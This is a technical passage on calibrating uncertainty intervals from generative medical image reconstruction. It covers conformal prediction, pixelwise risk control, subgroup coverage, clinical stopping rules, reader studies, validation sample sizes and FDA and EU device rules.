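Matching the average error does not give an interval a stated probability. Conformal prediction does, and the calculation is short. Suppose a clinic wants a 90% interval for one number computed from each image, and has 200 patients with reference scans that played no part in training. For patient i, let mᵢ be the mean of the number over the draws, sᵢ its standard deviation and xᵢ the true value. Compute the ratio

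rᵢ = |xᵢ − mᵢ| / sᵢ

and sort the 200 ratios. Then multiply 201 by 0.9, which gives 180.9, round up, and take the 181st smallest ratio. If this is 2.9, the interval for a new patient is m ± 2.9s. For a Gaussian posterior with the correct spread, the multiplier would be 1.645, so the correction makes the interval about 1.8 times as wide.

The proof assumes that the new patient and the 200 calibration patients are exchangeable. The new patient's ratio is then equally likely to have any rank among the 201 ratios. The interval contains the true value exactly when that rank is 181 or lower, which has probability 181/201, or 90.05%. Ties can only raise this figure. The argument does not require a Gaussian distribution, a large sample or a model that is even approximately right. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) uses the same ratio to decide when an MRI scan can stop.

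The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration patients as well as over new patients. With 200 randomly drawn calibration patients, the marginal coverage varies from one set to another around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A clinic could therefore do everything correctly and still end up with intervals that contain the truth 87% of the time.

In the two-variable example, the model learned a correlation of 0.99 between a and b, but the correlation in the clinic was 0.8, so the model's spread for b was 0.14 while its typical error was 0.63. With many calibration patients from the clinic, the conformal multiplier would be about 7.3. The corrected interval, 0.99a ± 1.04, has 90% marginal coverage and is only 5% wider than the interval from the correct posterior.

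However, the interval is still centred on the wrong mean, which matters more for unusual patients. Its conditional coverage is about 92% for patients with a = 0, 85% for those with a = 2 and 78% for those with a = 3. If the calibration patients had come from the training population, the multiplier would have been 1.645, and the nominal 90% interval would have contained the true b for only 29% of the clinic's patients. The clinic must also know the true b for each calibration patient.

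The guarantee also doesn't show that the spread was informative. If the clinic set every sᵢ to 1, the same proof would hold, and every patient would have an interval of the same width. A good spread narrows the intervals where the image is more certain, but a bad one can give exactly the same marginal coverage.

### Intervals for every pixel

An image needs an interval at every pixel, and the usual goal is to limit the average fraction of pixels whose true value lies outside its interval. Risk control starts with rough intervals and widens them by a common factor λ until an upper confidence bound on this fraction, computed from calibration images, is within the limit. Using the bound allows for the limited number of calibration images. If these images are independent samples from the clinic's population, the intervals will meet the limit on average for future images with a chosen probability,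 such as 90%.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues calibrated their pixel intervals for MRI this way. Their two networks learn a lower and an upper quantile of the true value at each pixel, using a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates by different amounts. They calibrated on 689 brain scans and 50 knee scans, separate from the training and test scans.

The raw intervals were too narrow at every acceleration. For the brain, λ rose steadily from 1.31 at 2-fold acceleration to 1.87 at 10-fold. For the knee, it was 1.42 at 4-fold and 1.68 at 6-fold. A factor from one protocol would therefore have been wrong for another.

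Multiplying all the widths in an image by λ does not change the correlation between interval width and error, so the high correlation they report is not evidence that the calibration worked. The relevant check is the fraction of pixels outside the intervals on the test scans, which they do not report.

The number of calibration patients also matters. The confidence bound uses a simple form of Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln 10/(2n)) to the observed fraction at 90% confidence. This margin is 4 percentage points for 689 independent cases and 15 points for 50. With 50 cases, the margin alone exceeds a 10% limit, so no interval could meet that limit, however wide. Counting each slice as a case makes the margin smaller, but slices from the same patient are not independent.

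Leterme, Fadili and Starck (2024), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for inverse problems*, saw the effect of this margin when mapping dark matter from distorted images of galaxies. Risk control gave needlessly wide intervals when the calibration set was small. Conformalized quantile regression, which picks one of the sorted calibration errors much as in the 200-patient example, avoided this. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over calibration sets, while risk control's holds for most of them.

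### Whether the correction needs generative samples

Giannakopoulos and colleagues did not use a generative model, which raises the question of what repeated draws add. Teneggi and colleagues made a direct comparison on two denoising problems, face photographs and abdominal CT images. They added noise to clean images, trained several methods to estimate an interval at each pixel, and calibrated all of them with risk control. For the CT images, they used 512 calibration images and allowed at most 5% of pixels to fall outside their intervals, compared with 10% for the faces.

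All the methods met their limits on held-out images, so they can be compared fairly by the average width of their intervals. The table gives this width for the narrowest version of each method, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Source of the intervals | Runs per image | Width, faces | Width, CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to predict quantiles | 1 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Network with random dropout | 128 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
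| Diffusion network retrained to predict quantiles | 1 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Draws from the diffusion model | 128 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The diffusion draws gave the narrowest intervals for faces, but for CT, the retrained network's intervals were about 18% narrower than the diffusion intervals and needed no draws. The task was denoising, so the results could differ for scans with a large null space.

They prove a second guarantee. From the draws for one noisy image, they construct intervals that contain each pixel of a future draw from the same model with a stated probability. This is always possible because the new draw and the earlier ones come from the same distribution. The guarantee covers only the model's future output and does not extend to the patient's true image. Only the risk-control step uses true images.

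*QUTCC* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) calibrates intervals without drawing samples. Its network takes the desired quantile as an input, so one network can predict the 5th percentile, the 95th or any other. Calibration adjusts the requested quantiles instead of multiplying the interval width, for example by using the 97th percentile when the network's 95th is too low. The width therefore changes by different amounts at different pixels. In tests that included accelerated MRI, the intervals were narrower than those from earlier methods at the same coverage. Each new image needs only two passes through the network.

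A generative model is therefore optional for pixel intervals. It is more useful for quantities that depend on several pixels together, such as the sum of the two brightnesses in the folded MRI scan. A quantile network could predict an interval for the sum directly, but someone would have to choose that quantity before training. With draws from a generative model, a radiologist can choose a new measurement later and compute it in every image. However, a correction factor fitted to pixels offers no guarantee for other measurements, such as a volume, which need their own calibration.

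### What an average guarantee hides

An interval can have 90% marginal coverage while failing a whole group of patients. If coverage is 93% in 95% of patients and 33% in the other 5%, the average is

0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 33% = 90%

The multiplier of 2.9 could produce these figures. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1.6 times the reported spread in the majority of patients and 6.8 times in the minority. The interval m ± 2.9s then contains the truth for 93% of the majority and 33% of the minority. Coverage of 90% in each group would require a multiplier of 2.6 for the majority and 11.2 for the minority. If the minority consists of patients with a rare disease, the interval is least reliable for the patients for whom the clinic most needs it. Testing marginal coverage on more patients from the same population would only confirm the 90%.

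Averaging over pixels creates the same problem within each image. If a lesion covers 0.5% of an image, all of its pixels can fall outside their intervals in every patient who has it without breaking a 5% limit on missed pixels. Leterme and colleagues note a related difficulty in their mass maps, where the guarantee held for every reconstruction method but accuracy around small peaks still depended on the method.

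Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam (2025), in *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography*, measured this effect in abdominal CT. They trained a quantile network to remove noise or improve low-dose reconstructions, calibrated it on 512 scans from each of two collections, and allowed 10% of pixels to fall outside their predicted intervals. Methods that controlled only the overall fraction of such pixels met the limit by covering too much of the background and too little of the organs.

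The remedy is to calibrate each organ separately. A segmentation network labels the organs in every scan, and each organ has its own correction, chosen so that on average at most 10% of its pixels fall outside their intervals. This made the intervals 25% to 39% wider. For low-dose reconstruction on one collection, the average width rose from about 38 to 53 Hounsfield units, the units of CT brightness. The overall fraction of missed pixels fell below 6% because the limit now applied to the most difficult organs too.

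*How to Trust Your Diffusion Model* corrects each group of pixels separately to make the intervals narrower on average. The 5% limit applies to the whole image rather than to each group, so one group can exceed it if another stays well below.

Calibrating groups of patients separately requires enough patients in each group. As *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) points out, conformal risk control needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases to limit the risk to α when the largest possible loss is 1. That is 9 cases for α = 10% and 19 for α = 5%. A random set of 200 patients would include about ten from the 5% minority. With ten patients, the conformal multiplier for that group would be the largest of their ten ratios. Its coverage would average 91% but would fall below 74% in about one calibration set in twenty.

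The software must also be able to assign a new patient or pixel to a group before the truth is known. It can use the patient's age, the scanner or the predicted outline of an organ, but not the presence of a lesion that the image may have missed. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026), for example, groups pixels by whether they lie near the predicted outline of an object. In the CT method, the labels come from the segmentation network, so a tumour that the network labels as liver gets the liver's correction.

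Local recalibration replaces fixed groups with a correction that varies continuously. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes a general move from one global correction, to fixed groups, to methods that adapt to the content of the image. Adaptive widths often fit the errors better, but they don't by themselves guarantee conditional coverage. The guarantee for Ye and colleagues' intervals, for example, is still marginal. Smaller neighbourhoods also contain fewer cases, which makes their corrections noisier. Vogt and Zanna had only a few climate models to learn from, and their factors for single locations were so noisy that they had to smooth them across neighbouring locations. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful conditional coverage for every recording, because almost every recording occurs only once.

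### Correcting the model during training

Conformal prediction changes the interval without changing the draws. Remy and colleagues instead use their coverage loss to change the model so that the draws have a better spread. Their pretrained models were overconfident, with Mira scores all below the calibrated value of 2/3, and further training with the usual loss did not correct this.

At each training step, they generate several draws for each of a batch of measurements with known true images. As in TARP, they compute the fraction of draws that are closer to a reference point than the true image is. If F(α) is the proportion of cases in which this fraction is below α, the loss is

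∫₀¹ (F(α) − α)² dα

averaged over many rules for choosing reference points. If half of the true images are closer than every draw and half are further away than every draw, as can happen when the draws vary far too little, then F is 0.5 throughout and the loss is 1/12. A uniform distribution gives zero.

A fraction of draws changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Remy and colleagues therefore replaced each yes-or-no comparison of distances with a smooth curve. They also fixed the sampler's random noise in advance so they could calculate how a small change in the weights would alter each finished draw. This calculation runs back through every step of the sampler, which they limited to 20 steps. They added the resulting loss to the usual one and continued training for 24,000 steps.

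The table compares the results with those from the same amount of further training under the usual loss. The last two columns show whether the Mira score was in the range expected of a calibrated model.

| Problem | Change in spread | Change in accuracy of the mean | Mira in range, 20 steps | Mira in range, 100 and 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow | +15% | −0.3 dB | Yes | Yes |
| Wave scattering | +37% | −0.2 dB | Yes | Yes |
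| Knee MRI | +58% | −0.8 dB | Yes | No |

Of the losses tested, only the coverage loss reached this range on all three problems at 20 steps. For fluid flow, the energy score and the pixelwise continuous ranked probability score also reached it and made the mean about 1 dB more accurate. For wave scattering, their Mira scores were 0.53 and 0.57, compared with 0.68 for the coverage loss.

Coverage could be wrong even when the Mira score was good. For wave scattering, the TARP coverage curve was still 28 percentage points from the diagonal on average with the coverage loss, compared with 35 for the better of the two scoring rules. Remy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the added spread may also compensate for errors in the mean. In their Gaussian example, when training was stuck at a wrong mean, the coverage loss widened the distribution around it.

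The MRI result is the most important for clinical use. When they ran the sampler with 100 or 500 steps instead of 20, the Mira score fell below that of the model trained only with the usual loss, whose score improved with more steps. They suggest that the added spread had partly compensated for the errors of a coarse 20-step sampler. Those errors shrink with smaller steps, but the compensation remains in the weights. The scans were simulated with a single coil and no noise, so the size of the effect on a clinical scanner is unknown.

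Remy and colleagues therefore recommend using the same number of steps for calibration and sampling. Calibrating with more steps is possible, but training time rises in proportion. Even with 20 steps, each training update took 18 to 33 times as long as with the usual loss, and the continued training for MRI would take about 25 hours on their hardware. A conformal multiplier also applies only to the sampler settings used to fit it, but a hospital that changes those settings can refit it by drawing new samples for the same calibration scans, without retraining the network.

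## What clinical use would have to check

Even a correctly calibrated interval at every pixel may not answer the clinician's question. Clinicians may want to know whether a meniscus is torn, how much blood the heart pumps with each beat, or how much radiation will reach the lungs, and each answer depends on many pixels together. The case for spread maps therefore depends on its last premise, that the map shows the spread of the quantity the clinician needs.

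### Why a pixel map can miss the clinical question

Suppose a region contains 1,000 pixels, each with a spread of 1 unit, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ across the draws. The variance of the region's total brightness is then

1,000 × (1 + 999ρ)

The standard deviation of the total is 32 if the pixels vary independently, 318 if their pairwise correlation ρ is 0.1, and 1,000 if they all rise and fall together. The pixel map is the same in all three cases.

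A diagnosis can depend on whether pixels change together, which a map of per-pixel standard deviations doesn't show. Suppose ten neighbouring pixels each have a value of 0 in half the draws and 100 in the other half. If they change together, half the draws contain a bright lesion, but if they change independently, all ten are bright in only about one draw in a thousand. The map shows a standard deviation of 50 at every pixel in both cases. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024), in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction*, point out that the same pixel variation could come from knee images of which only some show a tear, or from images that all show the tear under different noise. They add that pixel maps often show little except that edges are less certain than smooth areas.

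Averaging the spread map over the image can hide a small lesion. For example, an image of 100,000 pixels might have a spread of 5 everywhere. If half the draws add a lesion of 100 pixels that is 100 units brighter, the spread inside the lesion rises to about 50, but the root-mean-square spread over the whole image rises only from 5.0 to 5.2.

*Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) gives an example from pairs of scans taken at two visits. Two methods of mapping uncertainty highlighted the same structures, but both maps lost most of their information inside the region that had changed between the visits, which is often the region the clinician most wants to examine.

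Image quality measures can be misleading in the same way. In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, a network's reconstructions of 306 test cases were much closer to the fully sampled images than simple Fourier reconstructions were. At 4-fold undersampling, structural similarity was 0.78 with the network and 0.68 with the Fourier reconstruction. But diagnostic performance fell at both 4-fold and 8-fold undersampling.

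### Passing every draw through the measurement

The remedy is to compute the clinical quantity in every draw. Let f be the procedure that turns an image into that quantity, such as outlining an organ and measuring its volume, or running a classifier. For each draw x⁽ᵏ⁾, compute

zₖ = f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

The spread of the values zₖ accounts for how the pixels vary together. A team can then calibrate this spread on held-out patients with conformal prediction, as it would any other single number.

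Applying f to the mean image instead can give a wrong answer. Cheung and colleagues, for example, count a CT pixel as fat if its value lies between −150 and −50 Hounsfield units. A pixel that is 50 in half the draws and −250 in the other half is not counted as fat in any draw, but its mean of −100 would be.

This approach was tested on two tasks. In the first, a diffusion model reconstructed chest CT slices from 15 projections, with 100 draws per slice, to measure the volume of fat. The second was planning radiotherapy for 40 patients from 50 simulated X-ray views. The ten reconstructions per patient in the second task came from networks with different random starting weights, so their spread is closer to that of an ensemble than to that of posterior samples.

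The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the value from the true scan. The uncalibrated intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws.

| Quantity | Uncalibrated draws | Calibrated draws | Calibrated pixel intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat volume | 80% | 90% | 32% |
| Maximum dose to the heart | 58% | 93% | 65% |
| Heart volume | 44% | 94% | 23% |
| Right lung volume | 18% | 93% | 0% |
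| Right lung volume receiving 20 Gy | 65% | 93% | 2% |

The pixel intervals failed even after calibration because limits for single pixels do not give limits for a volume. An image made of all the upper limits is brighter, but it does not have larger lungs. It does not necessarily have more fat either, because a pixel can become too bright to count as fat. The pixel intervals for fat were three times as long as the calibrated ones but contained the true value only a third as often.

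The radiotherapy intervals exceeded 90% coverage because, with 30 calibration patients, the method has to use the largest error on each side, which guarantees 1 − 2/31, or 93.5%. The results come from 1,000 random divisions of the same patients, so they confirm the method only within one hospital's data. For fat, Cheung and colleagues divided slices instead of patients, so neighbouring slices from one person could appear in both the calibration and test sets.

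In *Modeling dose uncertainty in cone-beam computed tomography*, Hémon, Cubero and colleagues (2025) carried image uncertainty through to the radiation dose. Their network converts the quick scan from a treatment machine into a synthetic CT image suitable for dose calculation. They generated 50 plausible CT images per patient by randomly switching off parts of the network and adding noise of the size it predicted, and recalculated the treatment plan's dose on each image. The dose would be calculated the same way from posterior samples, although this method does not produce them.

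For each of six patients, a band extended three standard deviations on either side of the dose curve. The curve from the reference CT stayed within the band for five patients but left it in the high-dose region for the sixth. A correct Gaussian band of this width would contain any one value 99.7% of the time, so a miss among six patients is a warning, although six are far too few to estimate coverage.

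Parts of the method may make the band too narrow. Hémon and colleagues scaled the network's uncertainty using errors on training patients, which are usually smaller than errors on new patients. If the added noise is independent between voxels, it largely cancels along a beam's path. Neither problem could have shown up in the correlation of 0.65 to 0.72 between their uncertainty and error maps.

### Using the interval to decide when to stop scanning

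When an interval is for a clinical quantity, the scanner can keep collecting data until the interval is narrow enough. Wen and colleagues tried this for meniscus tears, with a classifier that outputs a score from 0 (no tear) to 1 (tear). A conditional normalizing flow generated 32 images of each knee slice, and the classifier scored each image.

The first check of the calibrated 95% intervals used 2,188 slices from 100 scans, divided at random 10,000 times. Coverage averaged almost exactly 95%. Because the data were divided by slice rather than by patient, the result does not establish coverage for a new patient.

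The stopping-rule experiment used 92 scans for calibration and eight scans from different patients for testing. The simulated scan started at 16-fold acceleration and continued until the 99% interval was narrower than 0.1. Intervals of a fixed width always required 2-fold acceleration. Two methods that adapted the width to the draws averaged 5.2-fold and 6.8-fold acceleration, with coverage of about 99%. This is good evidence that the draws help identify which scans can be short, but eight scans are too few to establish safety.

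The interval predicts what the classifier would output for the fully sampled image. If the classifier misses a tear in that image, a narrow interval near zero still counts as correct. Wen and colleagues deliberately leave out the classifier's errors and describe their MRI applications as preliminary and "not ready for clinical use".

*CUTE-MRI* applied a similar stopping rule to the volume of cartilage behind the kneecap and to the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A variational autoencoder drew 20 images per scan, and a segmentation network outlined the cartilage or the ventricle in each. The simulated scan started at 32-fold acceleration and stopped when the uncertainty fell below 0.5 cm³ for cartilage or 15 percentage points for the ejection fraction.

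| | Knee, uncalibrated | Knee, calibrated | Heart, uncalibrated | Heart, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceleration at stopping | 32 | 4.35 | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| Average error | 0.91 cm³ | 0.42 cm³ | 16.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Coverage (target 90%) | 17.6% | 61.1% | 20.0% | 85.7% |

Without calibration, every knee scan stopped at the first opportunity because the samples varied too little. Calibration roughly halved the knee error and cut the heart error by almost two-thirds, but coverage still fell short of 90%.

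The calibration sets had only five heart patients and ten knee patients. With five, the conformal rule requires the sixth smallest of five ratios, which does not exist, so no finite interval has the 90% guarantee. With ten, the rule uses the largest ratio. If calibration and test patients are exchangeable, true coverage would then fall below 70% for only about 3% of calibration sets, so an unlucky calibration set probably doesn't explain the 61.1% coverage. *CUTE-MRI* suggests that the calibration and test patients differed.

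The stopping rule may also have contributed. The calibration applies to all patients at one acceleration, but the rule selects those with narrow intervals. Suppose that at 8-fold acceleration, the interval contains the truth for 90 of 100 patients. If 20 intervals are narrow enough to stop the scan, and six of the ten misses are among them, coverage for the patients whose scans stop is 14/20, or 70%. A stopping rule therefore needs a separate coverage test on the patients whose scans it stops.

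When a clinical decision depends on several quantities, the chance that all their intervals contain the true values can fall well below the coverage of each one. If a radiotherapy plan depends on seven quantities, each with a 90% interval, and whether one interval misses is independent of the others, all seven contain the true values for only 48% of patients. Cheung and colleagues describe intervals for several quantities as a natural extension of their work, and *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) addresses this case.

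### Do uncertainty maps improve decisions?

There is little evidence from radiologists on whether an uncertainty map would lead to better decisions. Studies of generative reconstruction often have radiologists rate image quality, which does not test this. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI*, for example, two pediatric neuroradiologists rated 36 volumes for noise, contrast, artifacts and the clarity of brain structures.

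A breast MRI study by Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026), *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, comes closer. They trained a model to predict how a breast would look after an injection of contrast agent, using only the scan taken beforehand. Four breast radiologists each reviewed 40 cases, with a map of the variation among ten draws from the model.

Readers act on such maps. This one raised the radiologists' confidence in 32% of evaluations and lowered it in 17%. They asked for a real contrast scan in 88% of the evaluations where it lowered their confidence, and went ahead without one in 82% of those where it raised their confidence and left their assessment unchanged.

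It is less clear whether the radiologists acted correctly. With the synthetic image and the map, they would have avoided or postponed the injection in 64% of cases. When they later compared synthetic and real images, they judged that relying on the synthetic one would have caused a major change in treatment in 30% of evaluations. The most important figure for safety is how often the map gave confidence in an image that would have led to the wrong treatment, and these percentages do not show it.

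If all ten draws omit a tumour, the map will show little uncertainty where the tumour is. The model's design makes this a serious concern, because its draws keep the anatomy fixed and vary mainly in contrast and noise. If the pre-injection scan leaves the tumour's extent uncertain, draws from the true posterior should vary in extent. Joshi and colleagues instead present the fixed anatomy as an advantage over an older diffusion model, whose draws changed the extent of the tumour. A separate segmentation network missed the tumour completely in 29 of 300 synthetic images, compared with 16 of 300 real ones.

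Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, studied uncertainty maps that show where ten segmentation networks disagree. Four radiation oncologists corrected automatic outlines of the prostate and rectum in 35 patients without the maps, then corrected the same outlines with them at least four weeks later. With the maps, they changed 50% fewer voxels in the least uncertain parts of the prostate images. The three who measured their time also worked 14% to 33% faster, while the fourth only estimated it.

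The oncologist whose ratings changed most had not found the map helpful, so asking readers whether it helped may not reveal how much it influenced them. The reading with the map always came second, so practice may explain part of the change. Fewer corrections are an advantage only if the outlines were right, and a falsely low uncertainty estimate could lead a reader to skip a necessary correction.

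A similar danger exists in mammography. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. A spread map contains no explicit suggestion, so its effect on readers may be smaller.

A stronger trial would randomise whether readers see the image alone, the image with a pixel map, or the image with a calibrated result for the clinical question. It would include cases where the map is falsely reassuring. It would also count how many of the readers' decisions were correct, using biopsy, surgery or follow-up as the reference.

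### A validation protocol

A team should fix the clinical quantity, the intended patients and the required coverage before it sees any test results. In Cheung and colleagues' experiments, the uncalibrated draws had 80% coverage for fat but 18% for the right lung's volume. A team that chose its quantity afterwards could report the higher figure. Fixing the patient population in advance also prevents the team from excluding difficult patients later.

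The reference standard should not share the reconstruction's errors. A fully sampled MRI scan has its own noise and motion, and some reference scans are accelerated, such as the heart scans in *CUTE-MRI*, which came from a protocol with 2-fold acceleration. Independent noise in the reference makes a good model look overconfident. If the noise is half as large as the correct spread, a correct 95% interval contains the reference value only 92% of the time.

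When researchers simulate a fast scan by deleting data from a slow one, both images contain the same patient movement and the same noise in the retained data. These shared errors may make the images match each other better than either matches the patient's anatomy. Researchers can repeat the full scan to see how much a volume measurement varies, and use surgery or biopsy to get an independent diagnosis.

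The test should also use raw data that the scanner records prospectively with the fast protocol. Wen and colleagues and *CUTE-MRI* deleted data from existing scans, and Cheung and colleagues computed the X-ray views for radiotherapy from finished CT volumes. Such experiments can miss errors in the model of the physics. Heckel and colleagues note that the forward operator may be only partly known when there is movement, a deviation from the planned path through k-space or an uneven magnetic field.

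Testing at other hospitals and on other scanners can show whether the spread is still correctly scaled. Hémon and colleagues tested one patient from each of three other hospitals. The correlation between uncertainty and error was only slightly lower, at 0.60 to 0.68, but the average uncertainty differed significantly from that of patients at the training hospital. A new site therefore still needs a coverage test, even if the correlation there is good.

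The team should also report coverage for each important disease and patient group. If coverage is low among patients with a rare lesion, the clinic should not use a narrow interval to rule out that lesion, even if the posterior is correct.

When a lesion is too rare to recruit enough patients who have it, a team can add artificial lesions to existing recordings. If the forward operator A is linear, adding A(δ) to a recording has the same effect as adding a lesion δ to the true image. The team can then count how many of the model's draws show the lesion and identify lesions that every draw omits. The lesion should be added to the raw data, because adding it to the finished image would bypass the reconstruction step being tested. This test cannot show whether the model's probabilities are right for the clinic, because the team chose how many patients have lesions.

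Readers can also review images with inserted lesions. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* used realistic phantoms with known lesions and scored readers on both detection and localisation. Readers did better on both with deep-learning images than with images from two older reconstruction methods. The same design could test whether a spread map helps readers find lesions or leads them to ignore some.

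The team must keep the software fixed during the test, including the network's weights, the sampler, the number of steps and draws, and any segmentation network or classifier. Remy and colleagues' MRI model lost its calibration when they changed only the number of steps. Staff also should not keep rerunning the sampler to get a reassuring map.

A written rule should specify when the system must abstain or request more data. Giannakopoulos and colleagues explored a threshold equal to the highest uncertainty in scans with 4-fold acceleration. In an earlier study they cite, all images at 4-fold acceleration were suitable for general diagnosis, compared with 62% at 8-fold and 17% at 10-fold. They acknowledge that their intervals alone do not provide a rule for choosing the acceleration. Cheung and colleagues suggest flagging a radiotherapy plan if the interval for the maximum heart dose extends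 above 5 Gy.

Mammography again shows that abstention can work. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a reading strategy that uses the AI system's confidence. In a retrospective test on more than 40,000 examinations, the strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates. For a scanner, the test should report the share of patients who need a longer scan and the coverage among the rest.

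Finally, monitoring should continue after deployment and restart after every update to the scanner or the software. A hospital could give every hundredth patient a full reference scan and investigate if 7 or more of the last 50 reference values lie outside their 95% intervals. If coverage is still 95%, a given set of 50 has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. If coverage has fallen to 80%, the chance of an alarm is 90%. If it has fallen only to 90%, the chance is 23%, so detecting small changes takes longer monitoring.

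### How many patients the test needs

If the true coverage is 95%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 457

independent patients. If the same precision is necessary for a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients, a random sample needs about 9,100 patients in all. Recruiting 457 patients directly from the subgroup is much cheaper, provided the team does not pool them with the others without reweighting.

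The calibration patients must be separate from the test patients. Conformal prediction's coverage varies between calibration sets according to almost the same formula, so keeping this variation within 2 points takes roughly another 450 patients. The published tests are much smaller. *CUTE-MRI*'s test set has 36 knee patients, which gives a margin of about 10 points around a coverage of 90%.

One head movement can spoil all 100,000 pixels in a slice, so pixels do not count as independent cases. Slices from the same patient are only partly independent. If each patient has m slices whose misses have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is the total number of slices divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Wen and colleagues had about 22 slices per scan. With a correlation of 0.5, their 2,188 slices would count as about 190 independent cases.

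For a rare disease, a team may settle for showing that coverage is at least 95%. It can conclude this with 95% confidence if the intervals contain the true value for each of 59 patients. Even a model with 99% coverage would pass this test only 55% of the time.

### What medical-device and AI rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recently cleared deep-learning reconstruction methods. Giannakopoulos and colleagues attribute these clearances to studies in which images at 4-fold acceleration were diagnostically interchangeable with fully sampled ones. Those studies assessed the images, so a clearance based on them does not show that a spread map is calibrated.

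The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends testing on data independent of the training data, reporting results for relevant subgroups and describing how the manufacturer will monitor performance. FDA guidance is not legally binding. Under the agency's guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can seek advance authorisation for specified updates if it describes how it will test them. For a spread map, the plan could require a new coverage test whenever the sampler or its number of steps changes.

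The EU Medical Device Regulation requires diagnostic and measuring devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose. Manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy and monitor their devices after sale. A calibrated interval for a volume or an ejection fraction would be one way to state those limits.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that require assessment by an outside body. Manufacturers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and design the system so that users can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The EU has postponed these duties. Neither the Medical Device Regulation nor the AI Act sets a required coverage for uncertainty maps, so manufacturers and hospitals have to choose and justify one for each clinical use.
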